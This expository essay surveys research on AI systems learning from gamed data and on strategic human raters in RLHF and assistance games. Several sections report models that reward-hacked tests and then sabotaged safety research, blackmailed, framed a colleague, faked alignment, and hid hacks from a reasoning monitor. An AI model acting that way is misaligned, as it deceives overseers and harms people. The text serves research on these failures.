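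Even a complete log with secure logins would not reveal a false first entry. If a Gujarat auditor invents a reading of 140 milligrams and never changes it, the log shows no edits. The same is true if a nurse marks a patient as seen before any doctor has arrived. Comparing versions works best when the person who made the first entry had no stake in it, or did not yet know whether the case would miss its target. Otherwise the first and final versions may agree and both be wrong, and the hospital would have to ask the patients how long they waited, as the English survey did.

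## Language models trained on examples of gaming

A system that imitates the coders at the clinic with 190 codes will repeat their false entries. A language model may learn something broader from the same files, because it was first trained to predict a huge amount of text, including much about fraud, cheating and the kinds of people who do these things. It might learn only a trick, such as adding one particular code, or a general habit of pursuing whatever gets counted. Or the examples might change what sort of agent it behaves as, in which case it could start to deceive people in conversations unrelated to codes.

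Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks. A developer asks a model for a program and checks the result with an automatic test. The model can pass by solving the problem, or by writing a program that recognises the test's exact input and returns the expected answer. The second kind of program is useless for any other input. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The contractors in Texarkana did much the same with their pupils' final test.

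Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also became more likely to promote anti-human views when answering questions unrelated to programming.

### Training on written examples

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on written demonstrations of gaming. Of the experiments, this one is the closest to learning from gamed records, because the model only imitates examples and gets no reward for cheating. The tasks were harmless, but the training still led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere.

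Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same examples to train GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, collected 100 answers to each, and had another model grade how well aligned each answer was from 0 to 100, counting scores below 50 as misaligned. The model trained on reward hacks gave a noticeable share of misaligned answers, while a control model trained on very similar examples without gaming did not. So extra training on small tasks does not by itself explain the result.

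Tan and colleagues suggest that the training examples read as the work of someone with bad intentions, and that the model becomes more like that sort of character in general. But they also found that a model became broadly misaligned after training on eccentric answers to questions about taste in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nobody in those examples deceives or harms anyone, and a model trained on popular tastes did not become misaligned. Bad intent may be one of several things that can push a model away from its usual character, and the others are hard to predict.

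### Gaming learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking without examples to copy, because it rewards any solution that scores well, including one that cheats. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). The models in that experiment learned to cheat on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

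Jose and Stastny built a similar experiment with Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests to require wrong answers, so correct solutions would fail. A model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by making the program exit before the test checked anything. The instructions included hints about these tricks. As a control, they trained other models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed.

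Each model then took three kinds of misalignment test. In the first, an automated auditor led it through 101 scenarios, and a judge scored the transcripts on eight measures, such as unprompted deception. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misaligned models. In the third, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. The combined score was the average of ten numbers, eight from the audit and one from each of the other tests.

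Misalignment rose at about the point in training when a model learned to hack. Models that went through the same kind of training but never learned to hack showed no such rise. The models that hacked had learned more than a set of tricks, because knowing how to stop a program early has no obvious bearing on whether to frame a colleague.

### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Two research groups independently developed the same remedy, called inoculation prompting. It involves adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing that instruction when the model is put into use. For example, Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model afterwards answered in English but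 still often used capitals.

The likely reason is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Training raises the probability $p$ that the model gives to the response in the example, and it pushes harder when that probability is low. In the simplest case, a choice between two responses, the push on the score $z$ that determines the probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

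Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 60% with it. The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.40 with it. What the model does learn can also depend on the instruction, in which case much of it disappears when the instruction is removed.

Several results fit this account. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction worked only if it described the behaviour, and a placebo with similar wording had no effect. They also found that "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish only after they had taught the model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth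 case, none of their instructions made an untrained model cheat, but they still reduced cheating after training. Either the instructions raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples, or another mechanism also contributes.

What the model learns from examples of gaming seems to depend on the instruction that accompanies them in training. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the reward-hacking examples, and the broad misalignment almost disappeared. The model still produced the narrow behaviour it had been trained on, even without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues instead described the specific cheat, telling the model that its code should work only on the given test and fail on everything else. They trained a small model entirely on hard-coded solutions and checked its programs against two further tests it had not seen, a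 kind of back-check. The model cheated less and wrote more correct programs when trained with the instruction than when trained on the same examples without it. Two of the four instructions they tried left it better than it had been before training, presumably because a model can still learn correct syntax from hard-coded answers.

A model can therefore cheat on tests without becoming generally malign if its training gives the cheating an innocent explanation.

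### Whether inoculation works in practice

Studies conflict on whether inoculation helps in reinforcement learning. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues found it the most reliable of the remedies they tried, while Golechha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other downloadable models and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny did find a benefit. The models they told that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked.

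The difference probably depends largely on how much misalignment there was to prevent. Golechha and colleagues' models became misaligned only inconsistently after learning to hack, and each instruction had just one training run. Jose and Stastny's models became clearly misaligned without the instruction, and each condition had five runs. Jose and Stastny's study is therefore better evidence that inoculation can work, but the earlier failure is a reason not to assume that it will work on every model.

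The technique's effectiveness also depends on wording, in ways a developer could not easily guess. One of Wichers and colleagues' experiments trained a model on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praised it. Because the user was always right in these conversations, the model learned to agree even with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced this, but "respond as if" was much less effective. For emergent misalignment from insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that mentioning malice worked better than mentioning evil.

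Inoculation may leave bad behaviour in the model that can reappear later, and a test that uses only neutral questions can miss it. Tan and colleagues used an ordinary-looking instruction about writing code to bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that several common remedies can similarly hide emergent misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked more likely to misbehave when someone asked them to.

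### Documents that approved of hacking

An inoculation prompt has to be used during the training it is meant to correct. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could instead prepare a model in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a respectable practice that helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests, and trained a model on them before any reinforcement learning.

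The documents had the intended effect on every direct measure. The model spoke well of reward hacking when asked, maintained that view in debates and under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. After it learned to hack, however, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with the documents less than 1% of the time (1 in 126). The model was also worse on all ten components of the score.

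The documents had already raised the score on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, which might explain the result, but the result holds when that test is excluded. The model also learned to hack sooner, which might have given it more practice. Extra practice is unlikely to be the cause, however, because misalignment stayed flat once the model was hacking almost every time.

Jose and Stastny think that the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that their documents were too weak to break this link and may even have strengthened it. To check that such documents can affect later learning at all, they wrote another set linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already have. After learning to hack, the model trained on this second set gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. The explanation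 is plausible, but the experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked better.

The documents changed what the model endorsed without making the hacking harmless, so asking a model what it has learned may not reveal it. It also matters where a developer puts an explanation of gamed data. In these experiments, a sentence attached to the training task made the hacking harmless, which thousands of separate documents had failed to do.

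### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before answering, and developers read it to find out whether the model is cheating. The reasoning is then a record the model writes about itself, and the model's actual conduct is the true state. If training penalises the model for what the reasoning contains, it creates a reporting incentive.

This happened by accident in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model took more shortcuts and mentioned them less, whereas taking fewer would have been genuine modification. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with hacking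 became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more hacks, the numbers for every 100 initial hacks would be roughly as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
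| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by three-fifths, when it had risen by a quarter. The number of hacks the model admitted to fell by only about a tenth. The word count may have fallen much more because the model mentioned its hacks more briefly, or because it stopped discussing hacks it considered and rejected.

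Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks, for the same reason that diagnoses with no effect on payment are a useful check on an insurer's codes. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures are weak evidence of how often Gemini 4 Argon itself hides a shortcut. Other companies' models might respond less strongly to such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

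Such reasoning makes poor training data for the next model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 solutions, 200 of which are hacks, and discards every solution whose reasoning mentions a hack. If the reasoning fails to mention 11.2% of the hacks, 22 remain, making up 2.7% of the filtered data. At 36.4%, 73 remain, or 8.3%. Each remaining hack is an example of cheating without admitting it. If the developer instead trains a detector to recognise hacks from the reasoning, using admitted hacks as the positive examples, the detector will learn to classify unadmitted hacks as honest work.

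When a model writes a program, the developer can ignore its reasoning and run more tests. Much of the other work that models now report on, such as searching a company's documents or summarizing a patient's visit, takes more work to check. The developer could still back-check a random sample, as in the Gujarat trial.

### From test answers to claims and police reports

In all of these experiments, the gaming was visible in the training examples. A model trained on a lot of code can recognise that a program is cheating if it returns the right answer for one input and nothing sensible for any other. A false diabetes code, however, looks exactly like a true one. If Tan and colleagues are right that emergent misalignment depends on apparent bad intent, a model trained on claims with false codes should learn to overstate diabetes without becoming misaligned in other ways. The experiment with eccentric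 tastes in music is a reason not to rely too heavily on that prediction.

Some records contain visible signs of gaming, such as the reports of burglaries that Washington officers labelled as unlawful entries. A model trained to choose the offence from the narrative would repeatedly encounter the facts of a burglary with a lesser label, and could learn that its task is to play crimes down. Similarly, a diagnosis in a claim may have no support in the patient's chart. An AI coding tool would be exposed to that contradiction only if it were trained on charts and claims together.

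Real records are also more mixed than the experimental data. Taylor and colleagues' main training set consisted of examples of gaming, while Zapzalka and colleagues estimated that about one metastatic cancer code in seven was false. It is uncertain whether a small share of gamed examples among many honest ones would cause the same broad effects, and this may depend on how easy the gamed ones are to recognise.

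Research on inoculation is more encouraging about mixed data, because the developer does not have to know which examples are bad. Wichers and colleagues found that the method worked well when half of the programs were honest. Inoculating entirely clean data caused no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. They also tested the method on data much closer to ordinary records, 24,000 replies that people had written on a Reddit forum, chosen for being both persuasive and abusive. Four of five inoculation instructions made the trained model less abusive than adding a safety instruction only after training.

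Another of their experiments resembles the clinic with two branches. They trained a model to predict restaurant review scores, using a selection in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. The scores were real, but the selection made ambiance look far more important than it was. An instruction describing this false pattern recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost on reviews where the pattern was reversed. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse.

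The developer therefore has to know what the distortion is, which Wichers and colleagues give as the main limitation of the method. For diagnosis codes this may be manageable, because the payment rules show which false codes would be profitable. The developer may also have to describe when the gaming occurs. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs that came after a secret marker and 6,000 secure ones that did not. Telling the model that it was evil had little effect, but telling it that it was evil only when an unusual marker appeared worked well, even without identifying the marker. By analogy, a developer training a model on insurance claims should probably tell it that the coder exaggerates when a diagnosis raises the payment.

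Even a well-chosen instruction adds no information about the patients. Once the developer removes it, the model has to decide from the notes and its general medical knowledge whether a patient has diabetes. That could work if the notes include a blood test. If a nurse has invented the symptoms as well as the diagnosis, the model has no better evidence than the false record. The developer still needs back-checks to find out whether the instruction helped.

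Police reports would allow a fairly direct test of the broader danger. Independent reviewers could reread several thousand narratives and correct the offence labels. A developer would train one model on the original labels and an identical one on the corrected labels, then give both the same new narratives and unrelated questions about honesty and harm. If the first model downgraded more burglaries than the second but answered the other questions equally well, it would have learned little beyond the department's recording habit. If it also became more willing to deceive people, then gamed records could cause emergent misalignment even when they were written as routine paperwork.

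## People who misstate their preferences to steer an AI system

The coders, teachers and auditors described so far mostly misreported because the record would affect someone's pay, diploma or reputation. People who know that an AI system is learning from them may also misreport to change how the system behaves. Someone who wants a chatbot to give shorter answers might rate its long answers lower than they think the answers deserve. Whether this benefits the rater depends largely on who else the system serves.

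### One person teaching one machine

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching what the person does. Because the robot uses what it learns to benefit the person, the person has a reason to teach it well and nothing to gain from deceiving it.

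In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies, and the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

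This person demonstrates strategically, choosing what to make based on how the robot will interpret it. But the choice leaves the robot better informed, so strategic behaviour is not always deceptive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible.

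### Several people with different goals

The incentive to be honest can disappear when the robot serves more than one person. Suppose Ann values a paperclip at 0.6 and a staple at 0.4, while Ben values them at 0.2 and 0.8. Each tells the robot how much they value a paperclip, and the robot subtracts that number from 1 to get their value for a staple. It then makes whatever has the highest total value for the two of them, according to their reports.

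| Reported value of a paperclip | Robot makes | True benefit to Ann | True benefit to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.6, Ben 0.2 (both honest) | 90 staples | 36 | 72 |
| Ann 1.0, Ben 0.2 | 90 paperclips | 54 | 18 |
| Ann 1.0, Ben 0 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

When Ann exaggerates, she gains 18 and Ben loses 54. If Ben exaggerates too, he recovers some of his loss, but their combined total is lower than when both were honest.

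Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied this problem when people give demonstrations instead of stating their values. Each person cares about both the demonstration and what the robot does afterwards:

$$U_h = \alpha\,V_h(\pi_h) + (1-\alpha)\,V_h(\pi_r)$$

Here $V_h(\pi_h)$ is the value person $h$ gets from their own behaviour during the demonstration, and $V_h(\pi_r)$ is the value they get from the robot's behaviour once it is in use. The weight $\alpha$ is larger when people give many demonstrations and smaller when the robot acts many times. If a misleading demonstration lowers the first value by 2 and raises the second by 5, the person benefits from it whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.71.

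When $\alpha$ is small enough, the demonstrations are in effect votes, and a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 applies. A voter whose favourite candidate cannot win may do better by voting for their second choice. Gibbard showed that if people may have any preferences at all, only two kinds of deterministic rule avoid this problem by giving everyone a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do. These are rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person decide alone. In a majority vote between two outcomes, for example, voting for the one you like less can never help you. If rules may involve chance, lotteries over these two kinds of rule also qualify.

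Fickinger and colleagues also looked for a misleading demonstration in a small simulation. The theorem did not settle this case because the simulated people cared about the demonstration itself. Two people each gave a robot one 40-step path through a 5-by-6 grid of squares. The squares differed in three features, which the people valued differently. The robot pooled both paths and used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function whose best paths have about the same mix of features as the demonstrations.

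One person can exploit that averaging by overcompensating for the other. If a person's ideal path would score 20 on some feature and the other person's path scores 4, a path that scores 36 brings the average to 20. The researchers' program searched for a path that balanced bringing the average close to the person's ideal against the reward from walking the path. The honest path was best when the other person cared only about a feature that this person also valued, but the best path the program found was misleading when the other person cared only about a feature that was worthless to this person. The researchers tested a few chosen preferences with an approximate search, so the result shows that the incentive to mislead can arise, but not how often it does.

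### When misleading the robot is expensive

A misleading demonstration has a downside for the person giving it if they have to live with its results. In another version of the game, people take turns operating the robot and experience the real consequences of each choice. The robot then acts once for everybody. It counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and picks the option with the most votes.

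Suppose three options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to someone. To mislead the robot about their favourite, they must choose another option in at least half of their turns, losing at least 0.1 each time. Over ten turns they lose at least 0.5, which is the most the robot's single action could be worth to them. With more than ten turns, they cannot gain by lying about their favourite. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the demonstrations now matter too much for $\alpha$ to be small. The protection is similar to giving more weight to phone behaviour that is hard to fake, except that here the deterrent comes from the person's own preferences.

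This result assumes that the robot acts only once. By the same reasoning, if it acted 1,000 times, each person would need about 10,000 turns for the same guarantee. Developers usually train a system on a limited number of demonstrations and then use it far more often, and this check is weakest under those conditions. Even when demonstration and use last equally long, the benefit is modest. For three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues found that replacing announced votes with demonstrations removed the incentive to lie for one-ninth of all possible preferences.

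Honest demonstrations of favourites can also leave out important information. If two people each value a different favourite at 0.5 and both value a third option at 0.45, the third option is the best compromise, but neither will ever choose it. The researchers address this by carrying out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before, so that people move on to their next preferences.

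### Ratings that train language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to make a language model more helpful. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual version pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them.

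A rater loses almost nothing by picking the worse of two answers, so the losses that discourage people from giving misleading demonstrations are largely absent. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what a single strategic rater could achieve when a method estimates each rater's preferences separately and then combines them. In one of its examples, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about detail (these labels are invented here to make the example easier to follow).

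| Answer | Value to the brevity rater | Value to the detail rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Very short | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises total satisfaction will give the balanced answer. If the brevity rater pretends to dislike detail as strongly as they like brevity, the balanced answer appears worthless to them, its total falls to 0.50, and the system switches to the very short answer. The brevity rater gains 0.25, and the detail rater's satisfaction falls to zero. The same trick can work on a system that maximises the satisfaction of its least satisfied rater.

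Having more raters does not necessarily help. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a worst case in which one rater slightly prefers an answer that is useless to everyone else. The answer scores high on a feature that nobody cares about, so the rater claims to care about it intensely. The system then chooses that answer, and average satisfaction falls from near its maximum to near zero. This happens because the method lets one rater claim a preference as strong as all the others' combined.

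They also proved that any strategyproof method for $k$ raters will in some cases achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof turns each set of raters into an election and applies Gibbard's theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance. Suppose there are ten raters, and the method always follows the first. That rater likes answer A slightly more than answer B, while the other nine love B and get almost nothing from A. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 10. The result assumes that raters could have any set of preferences, so a method can do much better if some sets never occur.

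### Taking the median

If each rater wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own, using the median instead of the mean removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose three raters think an answer deserves scores of 2, 5 and 6. The mean is 4.3. If the third rater reports 10 instead of 6, the mean rises to 5.7, which is closer to the 6 they want. The median stays at 5. Any report of 5 or more leaves it there, and a lower one would only move it further from 6. The first rater can't lower the median by reporting 0 either, and the second already has the score they want.

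Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted this idea to RLHF. Their method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight that rater gives each feature of an answer, with a range of plausible weights. It takes the median weight for each feature across raters, and does so for every combination of weights within those ranges. It then scores each possible behaviour of the system using the medians least favourable to that behaviour, and selects the one with the highest score.

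If the method could recover each rater's reported preferences exactly, no rater could gain by lying. With limited data, estimation errors can make a liked feature look disliked, so a rater may gain a little by exaggerating. With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, the most a rater can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the range of things the system might do.

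The loss in quality is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from constants, logarithmic terms and a factor for how well the data cover the best behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons. That is a limit on how bad things can get, and the method may need far less data in practice. But Kleine Buening and colleagues' support for it is mathematical, and they did not test it with human raters.

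The guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. A rater's overall opinion must be a weighted sum of known features, and the system must be able to adjust each feature independently. For instance, it must be able to change an answer's length without changing its level of detail. The following example violates the second assumption because the system can give only a short answer or a detailed one.

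| Rater | Value of a short answer | Value of a detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The system gives the detailed answer because its median score is higher. The first rater prefers the short answer and can get it by claiming to value it at 9, which raises its median from 3 to 5 and makes the system switch. This rater is the middle rater on brevity, and would have no reason to lie if the system were settling only that score. But the system is choosing between two answers, so raising the median for one helps it win. Systems with many features have many such trade-offs, and each feature also adds to the estimation error.

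Collusion is another weakness. In the example with scores of 2, 5 and 6, the second and third raters can move the median to 6 by both reporting 6. This would leave the second rater worse off, so the third would have to offer something in return, perhaps support on another question. Someone who controls several accounts doesn't need to bargain. Adding two fake raters who also report 6 would change the scores to 2, 5, 6, 6 and 6, and raise the median to 6.

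The median can also give a poor result when everyone is honest. Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly dislike a feature (−1) and 40 strongly want it (5). The average is 1.4, so including the feature would do more good than harm, but the median is −1. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof treats the median as approaching the average as the number of raters grows. That is true when opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but adding more raters with lopsided opinions like these will not close the gap.

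### Picking a rater at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that the developer has estimated the reported preferences correctly, and ask how to combine them. One strategyproof rule is to pick a rater at random for each question and answer as that rater would. Lying changes the answer only when the rater who lied is picked, and that rater then gets an answer they like less. A single model whose answers vary with suitable probabilities can have the same average effect on each person, so developers do not need to run an actual lottery.

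The random rule is one of a family of rules that count only which side each rater takes on each question, not how strongly they feel. These rules remove the benefit of exaggeration but also discard real information. If answer A would benefit 99 people by 1 each and harm one person by 1,000, a randomly chosen rater will choose A 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such losses have no upper limit relative to the best possible result. Asking people how much an answer would harm them will not solve this, because anyone can claim 1,000.

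Real disagreements may be less extreme than those in the worst-case theorems. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the strategyproof rule to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and language-model answers (2,387 people for the last). The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total in these datasets. This makes the theorems less alarming, although some people who rated language-model answers still came out worse off than they would have with randomly chosen answers.

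Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooled RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. A rater who likes answer A best and sees B as its main rival can lower B's total by ranking it below C, an answer the rater thinks is worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in an idealised case where raters never make random errors and the training questions match those the system will face.

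The two results seem to differ mainly in how the system uses the scores. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the system chooses between two answers with probabilities that reflect the raters' votes. A rater who falsely ranks C above B will therefore get C more often when the choice is between those two. If the system always gives the highest-scoring of the three answers, the same lie can help A win without C ever appearing. Developers generally train language models to score highly, so the warning about the Borda count is probably closer to practice.

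### Evidence from people who know a system is learning

People change their behaviour to influence algorithms. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half the participants that an algorithm would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before a second five-minute session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player picked every song at random, so differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

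Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds. Those who thought likes mattered most used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered most. Most of these extra clicks may have been honest, since a recommender's goal mostly matches the listener's, as in an assistance game. But nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms, and some ignored things they liked so that they would not get too much of the same.

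People will give up money to influence an AI system. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. The researchers told about half of 213 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but responded to higher offers in about the same way. The same effect appeared in a second experiment, in which only other people would meet the AI.

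In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found across five studies that people who had trained an AI kept up their changed behavior even after learning that their responses would no longer train it. A developer who wants comparison data unaffected by the incentive to steer the AI should therefore collect it from other people, or from the same people before they start training the AI.

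These participants do not behave much like the calculating raters in the theorems. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which people trained an AI that would respond to offers in a follow-up session. Accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they rejected unfair offers. They seem to have been teaching a norm of fairness, so their choices may be a better guide to what they think people should offer than to what they would normally accept.

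None of these experiments involved people paid to rate a language model's answers, who may care less about the result and more about finishing quickly. The clearest case of sabotage is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations. According to Treiman and colleagues, users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and its account went offline within 16 hours. A rule that protects against one strategic rater would have done little to stop so many users.

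### Careless raters

Careless raters can also spoil the data, but they usually narrow the gap between answers without reversing it. Suppose 80 raters give answer A an average score of 7 and answer B an average of 6. If 20 careless raters add random scores averaging 5, the averages become 6.6 and 5.8, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin. If those 20 instead slightly prefer B and exaggerate by giving B 10 and A 0, the averages become 5.6 for A and 6.8 for B, so B wins. As with the clinic's false codes, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove this bias.

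Attention checks, questions with an obvious answer, are a standard way to find careless raters. Cen and colleagues excluded 50 people who had failed at least two. A developer can also repeat a question, since someone who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier answer. Strategic raters can pass both tests by answering the obvious questions honestly and lying consistently where they want to steer the system.

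Careless raters can make systematic errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it will teach the system to be long-winded, much as a strategic rater who wanted long answers would. A developer could distinguish the two by telling a random half of the raters that their ratings will train a system they will use themselves. Strategic raters should then change their ratings, while careless ones should keep picking the longer answer.

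Payment can give careless raters a reason to take more care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated raters as separate concerns, and points to schemes that reward honest opinions when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest schemes pay raters for agreeing with one another. Another, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks raters to predict what others will say, and favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and someone who wants to change a system's politics may be willing to give up a small bonus. Paying for simple agreement also gives raters with unusual opinions a reason to misreport them, because they will earn more by guessing what the majority thinks.

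## Inferring values when the demonstrator may be strategic

Strategyproof rules and attention checks help a developer who can still decide what to ask people. But a value learner often has to infer what people wanted using only a record of what they did. From the clinic's 190 codes, for example, it could not tell whether a coder was greedy or mistaken.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is the person's way of turning wants into actions, mistakes and biases included. A policy $\pi$ lists what the person does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if

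$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner observes $\pi$ and has to find the other two. It cannot, because some planner fits every reward function. For any $R$ at all, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and simply does whatever the person did. That is the whole proof. For the coder, the possible explanations include these:

| What the coder wants | How the coder chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | Sensibly |
| Accurate files | Sensibly, but with false beliefs about 90 patients |
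| To lose money | Always picks the worst option for that aim |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To enter exactly these 190 codes | Does whatever is most satisfying at that moment |

Every row predicts the same 190 codes, but an assistant built to help the coder might look for more codes that pay, correct the false ones, or deliberately lose money, depending on which row its developer believed.

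Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem of separating what people value from how they choose by assuming that they choose well, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so this assumption is often wrong. Watching the demonstrator for longer would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what the person would do in every situation and still cannot infer what the person values.

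### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward function that explain the coder's behaviour can be used to compute it, so the program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The "fixed habit" explanation adds only a few symbols to that shortest program, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

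Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior also doesn't distinguish their wants from the exact opposites. Someone who wants money and chooses sensibly behaves just like someone who hates money and always chooses badly, and the two descriptions are almost equally simple because they differ by only two minus signs.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than the fixed habit, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a person's social security number changed what that person would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but the result about opposites does not depend on this.

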